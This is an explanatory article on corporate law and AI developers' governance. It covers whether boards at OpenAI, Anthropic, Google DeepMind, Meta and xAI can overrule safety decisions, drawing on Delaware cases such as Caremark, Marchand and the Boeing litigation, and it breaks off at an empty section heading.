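# Whether a company board can overrule an AI developer's safety decisions

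## What a board is, and what counts as a safety decision

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. In a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), that authority covers whether to train a model, how far to test it and whether to release it. This power drew wide attention in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. OpenAI has since restructured. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a trust with no financial stake in the company has the right to elect most of the directors.

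The law nearly always allows a board to overrule its executives on safety. Directors who can dismiss a chief executive can also tell her not to release a model, or to release one she wants to hold back. Companies differ in whether their directors can use this power in practice. That depends on whether they hear of a decision in time, whose interests the law makes them weigh, who can replace them, and whether staff and investors will go along with the result.

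### Stockholders, directors and executives

Stockholders, who own a company's shares, elect the directors, usually once a year, and vote on a few large matters such as a merger. The directors form the board, which acts by vote; a single director cannot give orders to anyone. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everybody else. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this chain as the ordinary starting point for Anthropic's own arrangements.

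OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's law matters most here. Section 141(a) of its *General Corporation Law* requires that a corporation's business be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. The words "or under the direction of" allow a few part-time directors to be responsible for a company of thousands, because the board can delegate daily decisions to executives and keep strategy, budgets, senior appointments and anything else it chooses. The board can also take back any authority it has delegated.

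Stockholders cannot do the same. According to Open Casebook, a free law textbook, Delaware law gives the authority to manage a company to its board, not its stockholders, and every other state has an equivalent statute. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) reports that the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to let a majority stockholder install officers directly. Even a majority stockholder must first replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive.

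Stockholders can ordinarily remove a Delaware director without giving a reason. If the board is "classified", meaning only some seats come up for election each year, stockholders need cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. The plaintiff in *Roven v. Cotter*, a 1988 Delaware case on Justia, based his complaint on that rule. A classified board can therefore hold out longer against angry stockholders, whatever it has decided.

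In young technology companies the owners often sit on the board themselves. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares and insist on board seats to protect their money. Those seats let them influence the budget, the strategy and the hiring and firing of senior managers. Founders can lose most of their ownership in the process, as in one case the paper cites where a venture firm ended up with 60% of a start-up and its founder with 3%. A founder who wants a board to put safety ahead of revenue has to arrange this before the investors arrive, or persuade them to accept it.

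Fiduciary duties limit how directors may vote. These are legal duties to act with care (to inform themselves and think before deciding) and with loyalty (to put those they serve before themselves). In an ordinary corporation, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law. In other kinds of company, the duties are owed differently.

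### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and capped profits

A nonprofit has no stockholders and may not pay out its surplus to owners. Its directors serve the purpose in its charter, which can be as broad as benefiting humanity, and they often choose their own successors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law largely leaves it to the directors to decide how to balance these.

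OpenAI called its for-profit arm a "capped-profit company" between 2019 and 2025. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap did not determine who chose the directors.

### What counts as a safety decision

A safety decision is a decision to train, test, use internally, release, delay or withdraw an AI system in view of the harm it could do. Selling a subscription to anyone with a credit card is a safety decision if the model can help with a cyberattack, but setting the subscription's price is not. OpenAI was using the phrase by December 2023, in a document that the policy database AGORA lists as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. In that document, OpenAI set up an internal advisory group to prepare its leadership and board for such decisions.

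Release is only the most visible of these decisions. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. A board that reviews only releases would therefore miss decisions about whether to continue training.

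There is also no agreed threshold for the size of harm. In the document discussed above, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI can therefore treat a risk as systemic under this framework even if it falls well below the threshold for severe harm in the other document. Much of this is also still the company's own choice. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for deciding on development and deployment in view of catastrophic risk, is voluntary by its own description.

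### One release, from the test team to the board

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that is much better at biology than anything it has sold before, and wants to release it. The process below follows the one OpenAI set out in 2025, but the model, the people and the disagreement are invented.

The process starts with the test team, which runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals. The team compares the scores with levels fixed in advance. The scores suggest that the model could give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and the team writes this up in a capabilities report. The team cannot stop the release, but it can influence the decision through the report, which everyone further up depends on.

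The report goes to an internal advisory group of senior staff, which may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. In this case, the group finds that the model has crossed the threshold. Another report then lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or judge the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. It decides that users could bypass the filters too easily and recommends that only vetted laboratories have access.

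A "no" from the group is only advisory. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

The chief executive, or someone she designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts whatever risk remains. She can refuse a release that everyone below her supports or approve one that the advisory group opposes. For example, she might approve a general release when a rival is about to launch a similar model.

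A committee of the board comes next. Under OpenAI's framework, its Safety and Security Committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. Such a committee can block a decision itself only if the board has given it that power. OpenAI formed the committee in 2024 to study the company's safeguards for 90 days and send recommendations to the full board. A few months later, in its *Update on safety and security practices*, the company made it an independent oversight committee that company leaders brief on the safety tests of major models. Unless a committee has the power to halt a release, it has to persuade the rest of the board to do so. The committee in the invented example can only recommend, and it asks the full board to meet.

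The board can overrule everyone else. It may reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course, and it can dismiss her if she refuses to comply. In this case, the board adopts the advisory group's plan, and only the vetted laboratories get the model.

The weakness of the route is that a decision can take effect without the directors' approval. OpenAI's text has the board intervene "where necessary", and the committee can review a decision but does not have to approve it. Once the chief executive approves a model, it is released unless somebody on the board objects in time. Anthropic has a stricter rule for one class of case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the trust must approve when the company's case for proceeding rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger its model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

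The routes that safety decisions take within a company also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The next day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework itself. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The advisory group "may" review the conclusions, a wording that lets executives decide how far up the company a question goes.

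### Two directions of overruling

In the example, the board stopped something its chief executive wanted. It could also overrule her when she is being cautious. Suppose she accepts the advisory group's advice and keeps the model from the general public for six months, but the board, which includes several investors, votes to release it immediately. The power to reverse a decision or mandate another course also covers this order, and a report that left it out would overstate boards' value as a safeguard.

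An order to stop is easier to carry out than an order to release, because people need only refrain from doing something. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but the order must come before it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because it cannot recall them afterwards. An order to release requires engineers and security staff to finish work that they may think dangerous, and they can work slowly or resign. It may also conflict with the company's own promises. OpenAI, for example, undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further measures have reduced it. But "acceptable" is a judgement, and a board that wanted to release the model could judge the risk differently.

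A board may want to release a model that a cautious chief executive wants to hold, and its motive need not be greed. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses for safety while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company gives this as its reason for no longer promising to hold its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals do. Directors could use the same argument to overrule the chief executive. The argument is serious, but it is also dangerously convenient because almost any developer with a competitor can make it. Whether it holds at a given time depends on what rivals have built and how well they guard it, and directors will mostly learn that from their own executives.

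### Four questions to ask of any board

Legal power over a safety decision is of little use to a board that fails at any one of the following points.

1. Does the matter reach the board?
2. May the board decide it?
3. Whose interests must it serve?
4. Will its decision stick?

Directors can't reverse a safety decision they don't know about, and the people best placed to tell them are often the ones who made it. At OpenAI, for example, the company's leaders brief the safety committee. A rule can make this reporting less dependent on goodwill. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief its trust regularly, and the trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports.

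Under section 141(a), the board usually has the authority to decide, but a charter can move some of its powers to somebody else. A large developer is also seldom a single company, so whether "the board" can stop a model depends on which board is meant. OpenAI has a nonprofit with a board, a for-profit company with a board, and an Irish subsidiary whose directors, according to OpenAI, oversee systemic risk for the purposes of European law.

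Boards can reach different decisions on the same facts because they must serve different interests. Suppose a release would earn billions but carry a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm people outside the company. The directors of an ordinary company would have to justify refusing it as good for the company and its stockholders, which they often can, since disasters bring lawsuits and ruin reputations. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may also weigh the harm to outsiders for its own sake. The directors of a nonprofit whose purpose is public safety might have trouble justifying the release at all.

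Even after a board has decided, people who object may get the decision reversed without having a legal right to overrule the board. Those who elect the directors may replace them, investors may withhold money, and staff may leave for a competitor, taking most of the company's value with them. Fan and Nguyen recount that the day after the board dismissed Altman, pressure from investors and employees had it looking for a way to bring him back.

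## What an ordinary company's board can and must do about safety

An ordinary company has no nonprofit or trust above it, so its board's authority over a dangerous product comes only from general company law. That law gives directors almost complete freedom to refuse or order a profitable release, and mainly requires them to keep themselves informed. Shareholders who hold most of the votes can replace the directors afterwards, and at Google, Meta and xAI those shareholders are the founders.

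### The business judgment rule

Section 141(a) puts the board in charge, but directors would use that power timidly if a court could make them pay for every costly mistake. Delaware's courts therefore apply the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way* explains that a court will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and acted with due care and in good faith. This protection applies even when the decision turns out badly.

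Due care is a modest standard. Directors need to study only the information that is material to the decision, though they should read management's papers critically. A judge will look at how much time they took, what they read and whether they sought expert advice. The judge will step in only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

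Suppose a board must decide whether to release a model that would earn $500 million in its first year. The directors read the test results, question the heads of safety and sales, pay an outside laboratory for a second opinion, and vote to wait six months. A stockholder who sues over the lost revenue will almost certainly lose, because the court will examine how the directors decided, not whether six months was too long. The stockholder would probably also lose if the directors had done the same work and then ordered the release over the chief executive's objections.

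Directors must be careful about their reasons for refusing a release. They owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, so they should be able to explain how the refusal benefits the company, for example by reducing lawsuits, reassuring regulators or keeping customers. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Its two controlling stockholders had adopted the defence to protect the site's community-minded culture, and they could not show that it served stockholders. An ordinary board would risk a similar ruling if its minutes said it was refusing a release for humanity's sake, whatever the cost to stockholders. Few boards would record that, and a competent lawyer can nearly always find a long-term commercial reason to add to the moral one.

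The Delaware Code lets a board delegate nearly all its powers, including these decisions, to a committee of one or more directors. The exceptions are changes to the bylaws and most matters on which stockholders must vote. An ordinary company's board could therefore pass a single resolution giving a safety committee the right to halt releases, although it could ordinarily revoke that right in the same way. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. This protection is sensible, since few directors could test a model themselves. It also means that a board that accepts its executives' assurance that a model is safe will seldom face legal risk if the assurance was wrong.

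Directors can dismiss a chief executive who defies them even when the business is thriving, as the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed in 2026 in *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The case concerned Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England. According to the opinion, three directors heard rumours in spring 2025 that the chief executive's lieutenants were preparing another staff walkout and customer boycott. The three formed an executive committee without his one remaining ally on the board, then suspended him and key members of his team while a law firm investigated. He responded with a press and social media campaign, which included a website that posted the directors' contact details and led to death threats.

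The court upheld the suspension and the later dismissal. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, directors may act on credible risks without waiting for the harm to happen, even against a chief executive with strong financial results. That reasoning would also help an AI developer's board that had lost trust in its chief executive over safety. But the chief executive's sisters, who together owned most of Market Basket, wanted him gone, and an AI developer's board might not have that kind of support from shareholders.

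### The duty to keep watch

The rules above allow a board to consider safety but do not require it to. The law comes closest to requiring it in the duty of oversight, which lawyers call *Caremark* after a 1996 case. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of illegally paying doctors for referrals, and stockholders argued that its directors should have prevented this. When the Court of Chancery approved a settlement, it wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law.

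Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes two ways directors can breach the duty of oversight as it now stands. They can fail to set up a reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its red flags. Either failure is a breach only if it is in bad faith, which makes it a breach of the duty of loyalty. A company's charter cannot excuse directors from liability for disloyalty, so a director who loses such a case may personally owe damages.

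For two decades these claims almost always failed at the first hearing. One that survived concerned Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice cream makers in the United States. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the company had an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in early 2015. It recalled every product, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) notes that three people died.

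Blue Bell made only ice cream, so contaminated food was its most serious risk. The stockholder's complaint described a board with no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to bring safety reports to the directors. Managers had received worrying test results in the years before the outbreak, but the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors heard of them. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers talked to the board about operations in general, but the court did not accept this as board oversight. *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) quotes the court's holding that the complaint supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance or compliance".

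Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had pushed the noses of both planes down. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the stockholders' suit go ahead because, on the facts they alleged, the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports. The complaint also alleged that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem and let the aircraft keep flying.

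Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. According to Debevoise, after the crashes Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors, committed to having at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, separated the jobs of chief executive and chair, and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting.

Both courts decided only that the stockholders had alleged enough to continue, not that the directors had broken their duty. The Blue Bell litigation shows how slow the process is. A related suit settled for $60 million in 2020, but the original case continued, and by December 2025 the plaintiff's estate had taken it over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025). It became the first *Caremark* claim to reach a full trial, which ended in late March 2026.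 Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

### Why a well-briefed board seldom loses

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed the four bolts that secured it and not put them back. The plane landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Stockholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. This time the board had a safety committee, regular reports and minutes that recorded both. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed the case.

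The stockholders had used the reports as evidence, arguing over 95 pages that the directors had read one warning after another and ignored them all. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain why this argument failed in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. A warning counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it, it made the need to act so clear that ignoring it implied a conscious disregard of duty, and it concerned misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Regular bad news about an ongoing risk may simply show that the reporting system works.

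The warnings to the board included reports in 2022 and 2023 that the factories had for years failed to follow a procedure for certifying finished steps and recording the removal of parts. The accident involved the same lapse, since nobody recorded that workers had taken out the door plug's bolts. The court nevertheless found that the company had been "extremely attentive" to the problem, because managers kept telling the board what they were doing about it, even though their efforts had brought no meaningful improvement. How a board responds to a known risk is a business judgment, so the court did not second-guess it.

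This makes sense as a rule about personal blame, because directors who risked ruin whenever a report's warning came true would soon ask for fewer reports. But it is a weak safeguard for the public. If an AI developer's directors receive a careful account of a model's dangers every month, discuss it, record the discussion and keep approving releases, they are in a much stronger legal position than directors who never asked. The duty of oversight helps bring safety decisions to the board but does very little to determine what the board decides.

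Stockholders also face a procedural obstacle because an oversight claim belongs to the company. A stockholder must sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The directors normally control the company's lawsuits, including suits against themselves. To proceed without their approval, the stockholder must usually show that at least half the board could not judge the claim impartially, for example because those directors were likely to be liable themselves. The stockholder must show this with specific facts, before the full exchange of evidence. He can demand certain company records first, but thorough board minutes can also help the directors defend themselves.

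Court rulings on oversight claims have varied. Debevoise reports that several claims survived in the two years after *Marchand*, and that courts have since 2023 dismissed claims involving several companies, though some suits still survived. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes one of these, which alleged that directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, failed to set up systems to oversee compliance with drug regulations.

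Another, also in 2025, involved Regions Bank. Yim and his co-authors describe how its board learned of an illegal practice and let it continue for about a year and a half, apparently so that the bank could plan how to replace the revenue. The court held that this delay could support a finding of bad faith. The Boeing directors had also known of breaches for years, but the court saw no sign that they had chosen to let the company break the law.

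### Harm to outsiders when no law is broken

*The Delaware Way* states that a director cannot cause a corporation to break the law for profit. Directors who knowingly approve an unlawful release therefore lose the protection of the business judgment rule, however much money the release would make.

Lawful but dangerous releases are a harder case, and they make up much of AI safety. *Caremark* extends a little beyond illegality, since a red flag can also be a sign that the company is heading for what the courts call a "corporate trauma". But the trauma must be to the company itself. Blue Bell's outbreak counted because it nearly destroyed Blue Bell. If a product did great harm to strangers and little to its maker, the stockholders would have lost little, and the strangers have no right to bring the claim.

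In an invented example, the release worth $500 million also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. But the developer is worth $100 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million and its stockholders' expected gain is $400 million. An ordinary board may refuse this release, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of bankruptcy is a respectable reason for caution, but the duty of oversight does not oblige it to refuse.

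Much of the harm people fear from AI would also come through a customer, such as someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports a recent ruling that directors' oversight duties concern compliance inside the company and do not extend to detecting misconduct by third parties. That case was about a failed investment, and a court might well treat misuse of a company's own product differently. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

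The companies whose directors had to keep defending such claims made food, aircraft and medicines, or ran a bank. All of these industries have detailed rules and a regulator whose letters can put a board on notice. AI developers have had far fewer rules, but California now requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores its framework may be breaking that law, and a board that knowingly lets it do so would resemble Regions Bank's more than Boeing's in 2024. New safety legislation can therefore strengthen directors' duties even if it doesn't mention directors.

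### What public benefit status changes

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law gives directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) their balancing duty. In the invented example, PBC directors could count the whole $1 billion of expected damage and say so openly in their minutes, without having to present concern for strangers as a plan to protect the brand.

Under the statute, a decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed and disinterested and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, except that directors must weigh more interests. PBC directors could hear the same evidence, give the $500 million more weight than the disaster, and lawfully release the model. OpenAI's charter departs from this default by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

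People affected by a release gain no claim of their own, because under Section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest. Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not by itself count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the charter can shield directors from damages for it.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status gives a cautious board a better legal answer to its critics, but it does not stop impatient stockholders from replacing the board. Stockholders still choose the directors, and since 2020 a majority of the voting shares has ordinarily been enough to turn a Delaware PBC back into an ordinary corporation.

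### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. A subsidiary's board has little independence because the parent owns its shares and can replace its directors. Alphabet's board therefore has final authority over a Gemini release.

DeepMind's founders saw this problem early. After Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff so that year. Google had paid for the laboratory and was covering its costs, so the founders could only try to persuade it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, tying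 it even more closely to Google's products.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out levels of dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release may follow only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. The framework does not define that body as Alphabet's board, so an internal council of executives can fill the role. Alphabet's directors could reserve such decisions for themselves, but the published process does not require them to.

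Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them just over half of Alphabet's votes, according to the company's annual report for 2024. Both also sit on the board. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has no comparable voting power. Alphabet's directors could overrule or dismiss him and expect to keep their seats unless both founders opposed them. If Page and Brin both wanted a release, a board majority could block it only until the founders used their votes to replace those directors.

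### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chief executive and chair, held about 61% of its votes according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. He owns a much smaller share of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. His voting majority makes Meta a controlled company, meaning a listed company in which one holder or group elects most directors. The stock exchange exempts such companies from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

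Meta's directors have the same legal powers as any others. They could vote to withhold a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release, and the business judgment rule would protect them from a stockholder's suit, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove them. Meta's charter provides for a classified board, which would make removal harder, but only once the ten-vote shares that give Zuckerberg control no longer carry a majority of the votes.

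The *Frontier AI Framework* that Meta published in February 2025 leaves release decisions to executives. Specialists assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team then asks for more testing, requires further safeguards or approves the release. As chief executive, Zuckerberg can overrule that team, and he can replace directors who might oppose him. A refusal by the board could still embarrass him, and the public resignation of several directors might alarm investors and regulators, but he can choose to accept those consequences.

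### xAI

Stockholders who agree among themselves can drop a company's public benefit status as easily as they adopted it. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission. No public fight preceded the change, and few people outside the company seem to have noticed it for more than a year.

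SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's board is now the one with authority over a Grok release, and its directors must also think about rockets, satellites and government contracts. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's cases do not bind it. Texas wrote its own version of the business judgment rule into statute in 2025. It also lets some companies bar stockholders who own less than a set share, which can be as high as 3%, from suing on the company's behalf. Very few investors hold that much of a company as large as SpaceX.

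xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 gives designated "risk owners" responsibility for particular dangers. These are members of staff, and they answer through the company's management to Musk, who is also SpaceX's chief executive and holds most of its votes. If the directors of SpaceX ordered him to withdraw a Grok model, he would be bound to obey until he had replaced them.

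## OpenAI's first structure: a nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid a situation like the one at Meta or xAI, where one man's votes can defeat the board. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that they thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Altman had a motive to remember it that way, because he was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk, whom the other founders had refused to put in control. But his account fits the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, in which a nonprofit's directors had the final say and investors had no right to elect them.

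### From donations to investors

Altman, Musk and several other technology investors announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research venture. According to Fan and Nguyen, the backers intended to provide $1 billion over time, and OpenAI was to publish its research, code and patents for anyone to use free. Altman liked the nonprofit form because it came without "a duty to shareholders", though he admitted he had very little experience with nonprofits. In an early email to Musk, he had suggested that five people govern the organisation and decide how to use its technology for the good of the world when the answer was unclear. The first board had two members, Altman and Musk.

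OpenAI says that only about $130 million of the $1 billion in donations arrived, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from The Economist. Meanwhile, its researchers were finding that progress depended on computing power, which was expensive. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

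By 2017 the founders knew they needed more money and were discussing a for-profit company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer claimed that Musk wanted to own more than half of the company and that he stopped his quarterly $5 million donations during the talks. The other founders would not give him control, and he left the board in February 2018.

When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). It also wanted to offer recruits something like the shares they could get at a start-up. An ordinary company could have raised the money, but its investors would have expected votes and unlimited profits, so OpenAI limited its investors' profits and kept the votes itself.

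### How control passed down to the operating company

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, traced the nonprofit's control through four legal entities:

1. OpenAI Inc. was the nonprofit, and its board was the one with final authority.
2. OpenAI GP LLC was a company that the nonprofit owned outright and used to manage the rest.
3. OpenAI LP was a partnership in which outside investors and employees held stakes.
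4. OpenAI LLC was the operating company. The partnership owned most of it, and Microsoft put its money in at this level.

In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and share the profits. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner of OpenAI LP and the manager of OpenAI LLC. The nonprofit's board could therefore direct both businesses, however small the nonprofit's stake in them. Aprill and colleagues inferred from a tax filing that this stake was 50% or less. The campaign group Not For Private Gain puts it much lower in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), at about 2% plus a claim on all profits above the cap.

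The group calls this "management-level" control. It is stronger than an ordinary parent company's control because OpenAI's nonprofit directors could direct the business themselves, with no second board beneath them to persuade.

The nonprofit also had a tax reason to keep control. In a case about a hospital charity, a federal appeals court had held that when a nonprofit keeps control of a partnership, judges presume that the partnership mainly serves the charitable purpose. If OpenAI's nonprofit had handed control to investors, it would have lost that presumption.

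### The profit cap

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake turned out to be worth $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

*Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with later investors, though many people assumed that the same multiple applied to everyone. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it expected to set lower multiples as it made progress, and in 2021 Altman said the cap was in "single digits now". Under a hypothetical cap of 8 times, an investor who put in $10 million could receive no more than $80 million. If that stake came to be worth $1.5 billion, the remaining $1.42 billion would go to the nonprofit.

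According to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI later loosened the rule by letting the cap rise 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, three of them would lift the first-round investor's limit from $1 billion to more than $1.7 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from the $1.5 billion stake. OpenAI abolished the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, before three increases could happen.

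The cap did little to make investors cautious, because below the limit they gained from every extra dollar, as stockholders in an ordinary company do. Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023, and JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises* describes an internal Microsoft memo from January of that year that projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment. An investor with that much still to earn has a strong interest in the next release. The cap could have sent a great deal of money to the public if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but any restraint before then had to come from the board.

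### What the board could do

The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so an angry investor could not call a vote to replace them.

The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which its certificate of incorporation described as developing and distributing AI technology that would benefit the public. OpenAI's later statements narrowed this purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put this mission ahead of profit. The operating company's agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. As Aprill and colleagues note, it advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The front page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023),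 which governed another company in the group, has a similar notice about the mission.

The directors' duty to the mission could support an order to hold back a model or an order to release it. In its Charter, which set out the principles behind the mission, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A director could cite that promise as a reason to hold back a model. But the Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over its effects, which a director could cite in favor of release. The duty did rule out releasing a model merely because investors would profit.

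OpenAI also had a conflict-of-interest rule. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A decision to delay a profitable model for safety would seem to fall under that rule.

The board could fire the chief executive, and Altman presented this as a safeguard. He told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

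The board's most unusual power was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which the company defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, so by declaring a new system AGI, the board could have kept it from Microsoft, the company's largest investor. A lawyer told VentureBeat in November 2023 that it would usually be odd for a board to decide this, but that this board's duty was to the mission.

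The AGI clause had two weaknesses as a safety measure. First, a model can help someone make a biological weapon long before it can do most human work, and Microsoft would keep its licence to such a model. Second, the definition of AGI was open to dispute. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a possible understanding between the two companies that, for their contract, AGI meant a product generating $100 billion in profits. If they did agree on that, the clause could have taken effect only after the technology had become hugely profitable, which is late for a safety decision. The October 2025 agreement further reduced the board's discretion by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

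### What the board lacked

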